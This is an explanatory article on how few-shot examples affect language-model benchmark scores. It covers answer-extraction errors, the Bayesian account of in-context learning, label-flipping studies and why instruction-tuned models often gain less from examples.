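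One example is sometimes enough to correct the form of the answer. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take speech as input, using prompts that already specified the required format. A single example raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 66.8% to 98.0% for BLSP-Emo and from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Even with several examples, Qwen2-Audio got the format right only 57% of the time. The models that learned the format did not become good at the speech tasks.

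### A script that looked in the wrong place

An experiment on GSM8K by Cheng and colleagues is the clearest case of a gain that came from the scoring program. Their prompt told the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical markup. But the standard scripts they started from took the last number in the output, boxed or not, which could be wrong if another number followed the answer. For example, if a model boxes 18 and then mentions the next 7 days, the script extracts 7.

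The script finds a number here, so this isn't a parse failure, and the score can be too low even when f is zero. If the script picks out the wrong text in a share m of the replies, the formula becomes roughly (1 − f − m) × a.

Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box and scored the zero-shot answers again. These are the accuracies in percent for the two versions of Qwen2.5-72B:

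| | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples, original script | 91.58 | 84.69 |
| 8 examples, original script | 95.75 | 90.52 |
| No examples, repaired script | 95.83 | 90.27 |

With the original script, eight examples seem to halve the instruction-tuned model's errors, from 111 to 56 of the 1,319 questions. With the repaired script, the model makes 55 errors without any examples, so the original script had doubled its error rate by misreading about one reply in 23. Examples also seem to reduce the base model's errors by 38% with the original script, but almost all of that gain disappears when the script is repaired.

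The comparison slightly favours the zero-shot prompt, because Cheng and colleagues did not use the repaired script on the eight-example answers in this table. Truncated replies are unlikely to explain the difference, since the researchers found one overlong reply from the instruction-tuned model without examples and none with eight.

Examples also raised the base model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 70.60% to 75.82%. Cheng and colleagues list no repaired score for that test, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the form of the answers or from better reasoning.

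To find out which part of an example mattered, the researchers replaced parts of it with "xxx" and scored the results with the original script. They masked the questions first, then both the questions and the worked answers except for the closing phrase "So the answer is ...", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each step. It stayed above its zero-shot level when only the closing phrase remained, and returned to that level when everything was masked.

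They conclude that the examples mainly guide the format of the answer. The result for the closing phrase supports this, because "So the answer is ..." contains no mathematics. The other steps are harder to interpret. Masking the worked answers could lower the score because the model loses examples of good reasoning, or because it no longer sees how long to write and where to stop. The original script would give a lower score in either case.

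Later runs by Cheng and colleagues are more informative because they appear to have used the repaired script. In these runs, they replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH did not fall much in most settings. The content of the examples therefore had little effect once the script was no longer sensitive to the form of the answer, although it had mattered before.

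The examples also changed which questions Llama 3.1 8B got wrong. It made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but the examples corrected 92 of the original errors and introduced 91 new ones. Cheng and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

### No extraction rule is always right

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of maths problems in several languages, the original program for extracting answers returned nothing unless the reply contained a fixed phrase in the right language. It also assumed that a point marks the decimals, which is wrong for French and German. The researchers fixed this by taking the last number in the reply, the same method that was at fault on GSM8K.

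Even if the prompt and the script agree, a model may keep to the format it learned in training. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), the prompt asked Qwen3-8B to end with a line starting with "Answer:", but the model's training had taught it to box its answers. The same 4,000 replies to problems from MATH-500 scored:

- 18.55% when the program looked only for the "Answer:" line
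- 78.15% when it also accepted a boxed answer
- 96.35% with a program that also recognized equal expressions, such as 0.5 and 1/2

The last step compares the model's answer with the answer key. Examples can also affect this step, for instance by showing that the key writes fractions as 1/2 rather than as decimals. Cheng and colleagues found by hand a few answers that differed from the key only in form, including "100 cents" where the key had 1 dollar.

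The Qwen3 study did not vary the number of examples, but further training meant to shorten the model's reasoning also changed the form of its answers, which more often ended with a plain "Answer:" line. After this training, the model's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest rule and fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the most lenient one. Most of that fall disappeared once the program could also read plain-text answers. Few-shot examples that lead a model to end its answers the same way could produce an equally misleading gain.

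### When examples make answers harder to read

In the AG News study, examples had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The extraction program that Dwivedi and Soni used at first rejected far more of this model's answers when the prompt contained examples:

| Examples | Parse failures, first program | F1, first program | F1, corrected program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
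| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

The corrected program failed on at most 2% of the answers. Five examples seem to lower F1 by 0.54 with the first program but lower it by 0.12 with the corrected one, so more than three quarters of the apparent loss came from the extraction.

However, Dwivedi and Soni's explanation for the fault is inconsistent with the program they published. They say that with more examples the model wrote long replies in which the first program could not find the category. Their sample reply describes the article and then classifies it as "World", in bold type after a colon. But the first program, as published, checks whether a category name occurs anywhere in the reply, regardless of capitalization, so it would have found "World".

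The sample also seems too long to be a real output. Dwivedi and Soni capped replies at 20 tokens, and "World" comes at about the 24th token of the sentence. The cap would have cut off the reply before the category appeared, so neither program could have recovered the answer.

Comparing the two printed programs leads to the same conclusion. Almost all that the corrected program accepts and the first one misses is variants of one category name, such as "Science & Technology" for "Science/Technology". If these programs had produced the failure rates of 76% and 2%, about 148 of the 200 replies would have contained such a variant. Only 51 of the articles belonged to that category, so an F1 of 0.785 would have been impossible.

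The scores themselves look more trustworthy than the explanation. If parse failures hit answers at random, and p is the F1 with every answer readable, the F1 with failures should be about

2p(1 − f) / (2 − f)

This gives 0.51 for eight examples, which matches the reported score, and 0.29 for three examples, compared with a reported 0.30. The largest discrepancy is 0.05, at five examples. Dwivedi and Soni most likely ran a stricter program than the one they printed, which accepted only replies identical to a category name. An added full stop or bold type would then have made an answer fail.

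A similar problem may explain the largest gain in Dwivedi and Soni's study. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 rose from 0.525 to 0.865 with one example, and they believe the model could already classify the articles and needed the example only to learn the format. By the formula above, a zero-shot parse failure rate of about 56% would be enough to produce the whole gain. The model could fail that often under the 20-token limit if it tended to start with an explanation. But Dwivedi and Soni don't report parse failure rates for this model, so nobody can check this from the published results.

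Other researchers have also found that examples do not reliably fix the format. When small models labelled the parts of student essays in *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education* (2025), adding examples led to more badly formatted outputs and more retries.

On Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, every prompt for the hardest MATH problems included five examples that ended in the same sentence, but some models still ended their answers differently. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes re-scoring all 3,751 models with a program that accepted more formats and compared expressions better. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers. An evaluator who assumed that the five examples had taught every model the format would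 have badly underestimated those two families.

### Format and accuracy in calendar arithmetic

Most of these studies change the extraction program, but *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) separates the effect of examples from the effect of format instructions. Its benchmark consists of calendar and clock problems, such as finding the time one minute after 1:59 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward (3:00 a.m.). Answers must follow strict formats, such as a full timestamp with its offset from universal time. The benchmark's extraction program is fairly lenient, because it removes surrounding text and fills in small omissions before checking the format.

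The researchers tested each model with a minimal prompt, with a prompt that also explained the answer forms and the conventions for clock changes, and with that longer prompt plus examples. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 realistic questions, with the percentage in a valid form in brackets:

| Model | Minimal prompt | With instructions | With instructions and 2 examples |
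| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 (56.8) | 30.2 (100.0) | 36.8 (100.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 (56.2) | 20.8 (74.0) | 33.8 (99.6) |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 (54.0) | 45.0 (100.0) | 42.2 (100.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 (29.4) | 13.2 (64.2) | 41.0 (96.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.0 (0.0) | 28.8 (99.6) | 36.8 (100.0) |

Gemma-2-9B's score tripled between the minimal prompt and the prompt with two examples, a gain of 24.8 points. The instructions contributed 18.2 of those points and the examples 6.6. Phi-4 gained 14.2 points over the minimal prompt, but it did slightly worse with two examples than with the instructions alone. Comparing only the minimal prompt with the two-example prompt would have attributed the instructions' gains to the examples.

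By the split given earlier, 12.5 points of Gemma's total gain came from more answers being readable and 12.3 from higher accuracy on readable answers. The 12.3 points may not reflect better calendar arithmetic, because the instructions also explained which conventions to apply. The 6.6 points that the examples added can't have come from fewer parse failures, since every answer was already in a valid form.

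Qwen's results show why it is risky to assume that unreadable answers are as accurate as readable ones. The instructions raised its share of readable answers from 29.4% to 64.2%, but its score rose by only 3 points because accuracy on the readable answers fell from 35% to 21%. Many of the newly readable answers were probably wrong, though the instructions may also have made some of the already readable answers worse. With two examples, accuracy on readable answers rose to 43%, so for Qwen the examples did much more than correct the format.

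Llama-3.1-8B scored zero for a different reason. It is a base model, but the researchers wrapped its prompts in chat-turn markers meant for instruction-tuned models. With the minimal prompt, it mostly repeated or continued the prompt instead of answering, so the score doesn't measure how well it handles dates. Instructions alone raised its score to 28.8%, so fixing this failure did not require examples.

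### Missing answers

GPT-5-nano seems to get worse with more examples on the same 500 questions. Its average score across the types of question falls from 0.766 with two examples to 0.658 with eight. But the researchers did not have an answer to every question, and they counted missing answers as wrong:

| Examples | Answers returned | Correct | Correct, of all 500 | Correct, of those returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
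| 2 | 478 | 383 | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 456 | 370 | 74.0% | 81.1% |
| 8 | 412 | 339 | 67.8% | 82.3% |

The model's accuracy on the answers it returned rose slightly. When the number of examples increased from two to eight, the number of missing answers rose by 66 and the number of correct answers fell by 44, so the missing answers can account for the whole fall.

The pattern of missing answers suggests that the model did not cause them. There are 22 missing answers with two examples, 44 with four and 88 with eight, or exactly 11 per example. The benchmark has 11 types of question, and each prompt used examples of the same type as the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which comes from a different company, has the same counts. The simplest explanation is that the researchers took the examples for these two models from the test itself, left those questions out of the run, and later counted them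 as wrong. This is only an inference, and it conflicts with their statement that all examples came from the training data.

But it does fit the averages across question types. If eight questions per type were missing and GPT-5-nano got 82.3% of the rest right in every type, its average would be 0.665, close to the reported 0.658. If two per type were missing and it got 80.1% of the rest right, its average would be 0.763, close to the reported 0.766.

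If this explanation is right, the highest possible score was 95.6% with two examples and 82.4% with eight. The researchers mark GPT-5-nano's fall from 73.2% with the minimal prompt to 67.8% with eight examples as statistically significant. The test is correct for these scores, but the fall is probably not real, and examples may well have helped this model. The researchers could check this by scoring the minimal prompt on the same 412 questions.

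### When a format failure is a real failure

Whether an unreadable answer should count as wrong depends on what the score is for. If other software has to use the output, it should. When GPT-5.4 wrote tool calls that a program could not read in the BFCL test described earlier, no function would have run, even if the request was sensible. Examples that fix this make the model more useful, even if they teach it nothing about the task.

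*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) covers a similar use, turning clinical notes into structured records. Some outputs had invalid syntax. In others the program could not find a record at all, mostly because the model had started repeating itself endlessly, and a more lenient program would not have found one either.

If a benchmark is meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, and a person reading the reply would see a clear and correct answer, then marking it wrong is a failure of the scoring. The GSM8K script is the clearest example, because it penalized some models for following the prompt's instructions. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, argues that small differences such as bold type should count in tests of instruction-following but not in other scores. These differences can change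 rankings. On MMLU, Gemma-3-27B ranked above Qwen-3-32B when a program searched the answers for fixed patterns, but below it when people judged them.

Evaluators disagree most about models that ignore a format shown in the examples. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, on Hugging Face's site, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model had scored so low on MATH. The leaderboard's staff replied that its answers did not match the format in the examples and so did not count, even if they were mathematically correct. For GSM1k, a set of grade-school maths problems, Scale Labs instead had people pick out the final answers, and every model's accuracy was higher than under automatic scoring.

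Scale's choice is better for a maths benchmark. The staff's rule combines mathematical ability and imitation of the examples' format in a single score, so a reader can't tell how well the model does at either. The rule makes more sense if the prompt states the format explicitly and a real user would depend on it.

Some researchers leave unreadable answers out of the calculation, which amounts to reporting a instead of (1 − f) × a. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does this after a manual check of 500 replies, in which the program failed on 1.3%. Most of those replies contained contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The researchers justify leaving them out by arguing that they are genuine failures of the models, but that is a reason to count them as wrong. At 1.3% the choice hardly matters, but for Model Y at the start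 of this section, leaving out unreadable answers would hide the entire difference between 20% and 10% errors.

Even strong models lose points because of how their answers are formatted. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) used linguistics problems and a scoring program that compared answers line by line, so one missing line could make every later answer count as wrong. Light repairs to the outputs, such as removing item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose outputs were already clean gained nothing. The repairs changed only the text that reached the scoring program, so an evaluator can run the same check, with little extra work, on saved outputs produced with and without examples. If the examples still raise the score after the repairs, format doesn't explain the whole gain.

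## Examples that tell the model which task it faces

Examples can raise a score even when the scoring program reads every answer correctly, because they show the model which task to do. The text "Marie Curie was" could continue with "Polish", "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Polish" is by far the most likely continuation, though neither sentence contains information about Marie Curie.

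Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use a prompt like this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. (In-context learning is the usual name for what a model does with examples in its prompt.) They start from the training text. Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for instance, often goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a model must infer from the opening words what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues argue that a prompt full of examples sets off the same inference, and that what the model infers is the task. The probability of an answer is then a weighted average over the possible tasks:

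p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

On this account, examples do not make the model better at any task. They only move weight towards the right one.

### Equal ability, unequal gains

Bayes' rule gives the size of that move. For the right task T against a single alternative, its odds form is

odds of T after k examples = odds of T before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

where rᵢ is how many times more probable example i is under T than under the alternative.

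From the instruction alone, a hypothetical confident model gives the right task a probability of 95% (odds of 19 to 1), and a hypothetical unsure model gives it 20% (1 to 4). For both models, each few-shot example multiplies the odds of the right task by 5. Both get 90% of the questions right if they do the right task and none if they do the wrong one.

| Examples | Confident model: probability of right task | Confident model: accuracy | Unsure model: probability of right task | Unsure model: accuracy |
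| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% | 85.5% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 87.2% |

Two examples multiply the odds by 25, to 475 to 1 for the confident model and 6.25 to 1 for the unsure one. The confident model gains about 4 points and the unsure one about 60, though they are equally good at the task. Both curves then flatten just below 90%, because the remaining errors don't come from applying the wrong task. Schoch and Ji's averages flattened similarly after about eight examples.

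Models can also differ in how much they learn from each example. Suppose a third model initially gives the right task a probability of 20%, but each example multiplies the odds of that task by only 1.5. Two examples then raise the probability to 36%, which gives an accuracy of 32%. So a small gain can mean that the model had already identified the task or that it makes poor use of examples. Here the zero-shot scores of 85.5% and 18% would distinguish the two cases, but on a real benchmark a low zero-shot score could also mean that the model cannot do the task.

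Xie and colleagues proved more generally that, as the number of examples grows, the weight of every wrong task shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, and the predictions become as accurate as possible. This holds only if each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Both the questions and the answers in the examples provide evidence about the task, so longer examples help.

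They then trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples made no difference when the training text contained only one pattern, and they did not help when the prompt used a pattern absent from the training text. In these experiments, the models could use examples to select a task already in their training data but not to learn a new one.

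### Random labels

If examples mainly identify the task, their answers need not be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, the largest being GPT-3. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every answer with one chosen at random from the allowed labels. Across 26 datasets, scores typically fell by no more than 5 points, averaging a drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models kept most of their gain over the zero-shot prompt.

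Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. When Min and colleagues removed the labels, scores fell to about the zero-shot level or below. They concluded that the examples helped mostly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the layout. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to detect illicit promotions, found a similar effect of missing labels. A Mistral model performed worse with 32 unlabeled examples than with no examples.

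The random-label result is weak evidence that correct labels matter little. On a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. Several of the models were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct examples, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. Individual results also varied more than the averages show. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J by nearly 14 points.

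### Recognizing a task and learning one

A year later, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways a model might use examples. In task recognition, the model uses the examples only to identify a task it can already do, so shuffling the labels among the questions would not change its answer. In task learning, the model learns how questions map to labels from the example pairs.

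To measure recognition, Pan and colleagues used random labels, as Min and colleagues had. To measure learning, they removed every hint about the task from the prompt and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

Scores with random labels were above chance even for the smallest models, but they barely rose with model size or more examples, whereas scores with arbitrary symbols rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with symbols as with real labels. Random labels lowered the scores of larger models more, so the small effect that Min and colleagues had found was partly due to the models they used.

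The symbol test may not measure learning in a strong sense, because a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones only has to work out which symbol stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

Training partly determines the balance between recognition and learning. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with poorer use of examples. Two models of the same size could therefore respond differently to the same prompt.

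### Flipped labels

Random labels contain no consistent rule, so a model that ignores them loses little. Flipped labels are a harder test because they do follow a rule, with every positive review labeled "negative" and every negative review labeled "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 such examples per label and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the examples perfectly would score far below 50%.

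OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correctly labeled examples but 22.5% when the labels were flipped. Small models' scores barely changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell no further than the level of guessing. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what a label normally means. Instruction tuning made models less able to do this. With flipped labels, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below guessing. However, the instruction-tuned versions did better than the base models when the labels were meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar".

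Bayes' rule offers a simple explanation. The training text overwhelmingly uses "positive" in its ordinary sense. If a model starts with odds of a million to one against a swapped meaning, and each example favours the swap 5 to 1, it takes nine examples to make the swapped meaning more likely. The results in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fit this explanation. A formula for how a model's beliefs change predicted how much probability it would give to flipped labels, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. It took many more examples to make the model flip labels than adopt a persona.

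Later studies give less support to the claim about size. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reported that flipped labels usually lowered the scores of LLaMA and Falcon models significantly. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters moved towards flipped labels on some tasks as the number of examples grew. So did models that do not use the transformer design behind most language models.

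Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, drew the opposite conclusion from tests of eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are some of the accuracies for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, leaving out answers that the program could not match to a label:

| Dataset | What the model must decide | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
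| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| AG News | The topic of an article | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |

In Krishna Kumar's SST-2 results, eight examples with flipped labels cut the small model's accuracy by 43 points, and slightly more than half of its answers followed the flipped labels. The model therefore partly adopted the new rule. Krishna Kumar argues that models of this size cannot override a label's meaning, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

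QQP is the best evidence in the table for task recognition. Examples with flipped labels raised accuracy by 31 points and correctly labelled ones raised it by 37.8, so most of the gain did not depend on correct labels. The zero-shot score was below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced two-way choice, so the examples may only have corrected a bias towards one answer. MRPC poses nearly the same problem, but correct examples lowered the score there.

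### When the labels matter most

The labels in the examples can largely control the model's answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small base models eight examples that all had the same label, then asked questions whose answer was the other label. In telling dogs from cats, the models' accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples used both labels. Qwen3-8B recognized 42% of the dogs when given seven "cat" examples and one "dog" example, but none when all eight examples were "cat".

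Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models then gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account because varied nonsense should carry no information about the task. This objection is not convincing, because after eight examples in which the answer is never an animal, it is reasonable to infer that the next answer will not be one. Identical labels are also good evidence for a task in which the answer never changes, as Liu acknowledges. The experiments do show that a model can take the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers.

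Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, compared labelled examples with written definitions on three collections of political text, including news reports about protests. Each category in these collections has a name and a definition. When the researchers attached the definitions to the wrong names, Mistral-7B mostly ignored the change. On the protest reports, 10.8% of its answers matched the new definitions and 55.8% matched the original ones.

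Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the texts most similar to each test question and added them to the prompt. When these examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was between 0.021 and 0.025. F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704 when the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions.

Min and colleagues found that labels hardly mattered, but they chose their examples at random. Similar examples often have the same label as the test question, so they partly reveal the answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this by using the most common label among the retrieved examples as the prediction, without a language model. On the two datasets with large gains, this vote achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement. Randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons. An evaluator who picks similar examples for each question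 therefore measures something other than task recognition, and the score isn't comparable to one from fixed examples.

Some wrong labels do more harm than others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that, in prompts with many examples, labels a model had generated itself worked much better than correct labels with the same number of errors added at random. The researchers suspect that the generated labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. In Bayesian terms, random mistakes are improbable under any task, but mistakes that follow a pattern can still point to a single task.

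### Attention heads that recognize the task

Some of this is visible inside the network. A transformer contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier parts of the prompt to the current position. One well-studied type, the induction head, finds earlier places where the current token occurred and copies what came next. In a prompt where each example ends with "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative", an induction head at the last colon finds the earlier colons and makes both "positive" and "negative" more probable.

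Task recognition narrows the answer down to the labels, and task learning chooses between them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) gave every attention head a recognition score for how strongly its output pushes towards the labels as a group, and a learning score for how strongly it favours the correct label over the others. Heads with high recognition scores overlapped heavily with the induction heads and attended more to the labels in the examples, while heads with high learning scores attended more to the test question.

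Yang and colleagues then switched off the top 3% of each kind in Llama 3 8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy dropped by about 30%, with the model choosing the wrong label more often.

They also recorded the output of the recognition heads on few-shot prompts and added it to the model's internal state on zero-shot prompts. This raised zero-shot accuracy to about the few-shot level. Adding the learning heads' output instead helped less. They conclude that poor zero-shot scores come mainly from weak task recognition.

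That conclusion holds for the classification tasks, where Yang and colleagues count a model that replies "great" instead of "positive" as failing to recognize the task. An extraction program would record the same reply as a parse failure, so their measure of recognition overlaps with the format errors described earlier, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The learning heads had the larger effect when the task was writing positive or negative film reviews, which has no fixed labels.

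Liu's experiments suggest that the label set can displace an answer the model has already computed. Liu read off the favoured answer at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. In the middle layers, it was almost always correct, even when all the examples had the wrong label. By layer 14, accuracy with those examples had fallen to zero, compared with 49% for examples with both labels.

### Do instructions and examples have the same effect inside the model?

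In the odds calculation, an instruction and an example are interchangeable evidence about the task. Min and colleagues likewise guessed that the two play largely the same role. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions and examples have the same effect inside the network.

They used function vectors, a method that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. To extract one for a task such as naming a country's capital, the researchers

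1. run many few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly and record each attention head's average output at the last token;
2. run prompts with shuffled labels, replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes;
3. take the 20 heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs.

The sum is the function vector. When a prompt does not specify the task, adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform it. Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions, using unrelated text of similar length in place of the shuffled examples. In the best models, adding the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

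The example and instruction vectors came from mostly different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, the two shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even four is more than chance would predict, since two random sets of 20 from an 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. In some cases, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from the greater strength of the combined vector rather than from extra information.

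These results revise the guess by Min and colleagues but do not contradict the Bayesian account, which describes how answers depend on the prompt, not which components produce them. They also suggest why models differ. If a network processes instructions and examples through partly separate components, it can be good at using one and poor at using the other. Example vectors worked in base models too, whereas instruction vectors worked much better after models were trained to follow requests.

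The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and about 50 simple tasks. Davidson and colleagues left out some classification tasks where the instruction alone did not make the answer format clear, and examples and instructions might differ most on those tasks. They also note that their method could have missed a shared representation.

### Where the Bayesian account fails

The Bayesian account explains why a confident model gains little from examples, but not why a model that does well without them would lose a lot when given them. On AG News, two examples cut Llama 3.3 70B's F1 by 30%, even with the corrected extraction program. The confident model in the table above would lose as much, falling from 85.5% to 60%, only if each of the two examples favoured the wrong task by about 3 to 1.

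An unlucky example can lower the model's probability for the right task, but correct examples should not lower it on average. Suppose five in six examples of the right task favour it 5 to 1, and the sixth favours the wrong task 5 to 1. One example then moves the confident model from 95% to either 99.0% or 79.2%, for an average of 95.7%. In general, the average probability of the right task cannot fall if the examples really come from that task and the model judges their probabilities correctly.

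Researchers have also tested the account more directly, using a feature of Bayesian beliefs called the martingale property. A Bayesian learner's expected belief after the next example equals its current belief, because a learner that expected its belief to change in a particular direction should already have changed it. The confident model, for example, is 95% sure of the task, so it assigns an 80% probability to the next example favouring the right task. Its expected confidence after that example is 0.8 × 99.0% + 0.2 × 79.2% = 95%, the same as before. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study from the same year which found that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This rules out the account as an exact description, but it could still be a useful approximation of when examples help.

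Xie and colleagues found that in some of their artificial settings, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level with the first few examples and recovered with more. They suggest that the unnatural layout of a few-shot prompt interferes with the model's predictions until the evidence about the task outweighs it. That could explain a temporary drop, but Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout still scored well below their zero-shot levels on AG News with eight examples.

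The losses in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* are even harder to explain as confusion about the task, because every example and test question in its film review test came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and answer only "positive" or "negative". The researchers rewrote some of the examples with negations, such as "I can't say ... that this film is wonderful", and updated the labels so that every example was still correct. Accuracy fell across model families and sizes, in some cases below the zero-shot level.

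They propose that, besides the task, the model may infer what kind of text to expect, which features matter and what a solution should look like. Many examples with negations could then lead it to expect reversed meanings in ordinary reviews. This preserves the idea of a hidden variable, but if the variable can include any assumption about the prompt, the account can explain almost any loss after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which assumption a set of examples encourages and which questions the model will then get wrong.

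## Why instruction-tuned and reasoning models often gain less

On the Bayesian account, a model that has already identified the task gains little from examples. Instruction tuning trains a model to identify tasks from written requests, and reasoning training trains it to solve problems without a worked solution to copy. Both should make examples less useful, and they often do. But a model can also gain little because it already knows the benchmark's type of question, and some reasoning models still gain a lot from examples on other tasks.

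### Early instruction tuning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets, rewritten as plain-language requests, and called the result FLAN. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, they trained a separate copy for each type of task, leaving out every dataset of that type.

Without examples, and with the best prompt template for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had no examples, and on 10 when GPT-3 was given examples. So instruction tuning could replace much of what examples did for a base model. It helped less on tasks that consist of finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing, and FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven of these.

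Adding up to 16 examples to the prompt still raised FLAN's average score on every type of task. The score rose most on translation, turning structured data into text, and answering factual questions from memory, all tasks where the answer could be almost any text. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples clarified the output format. FLAN's classification prompts already listed the allowed answers, so examples probably added less information there.

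The researchers also included examples in FLAN's training prompts for this experiment. A model trained only on instructions without examples might have gained less from few-shot prompting.

### Worked solutions and newer models

By 2025, worked examples no longer improved the maths scores of some instruction-tuned models. Cheng and colleagues found this after fixing the script that had misread zero-shot answers on GSM8K.

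One study selected eight examples in seven different ways, including at random, for variety and by the number of reasoning steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, most selections scored about the same as a prompt with no examples (zero-shot), or lower, on both GSM8K and MATH. Changing the number of examples made little difference. The best settings on GSM8K beat the zero-shot prompt by about 0.2 points, or two to three questions out of 1,319, and nearly all settings on MATH scored below it.

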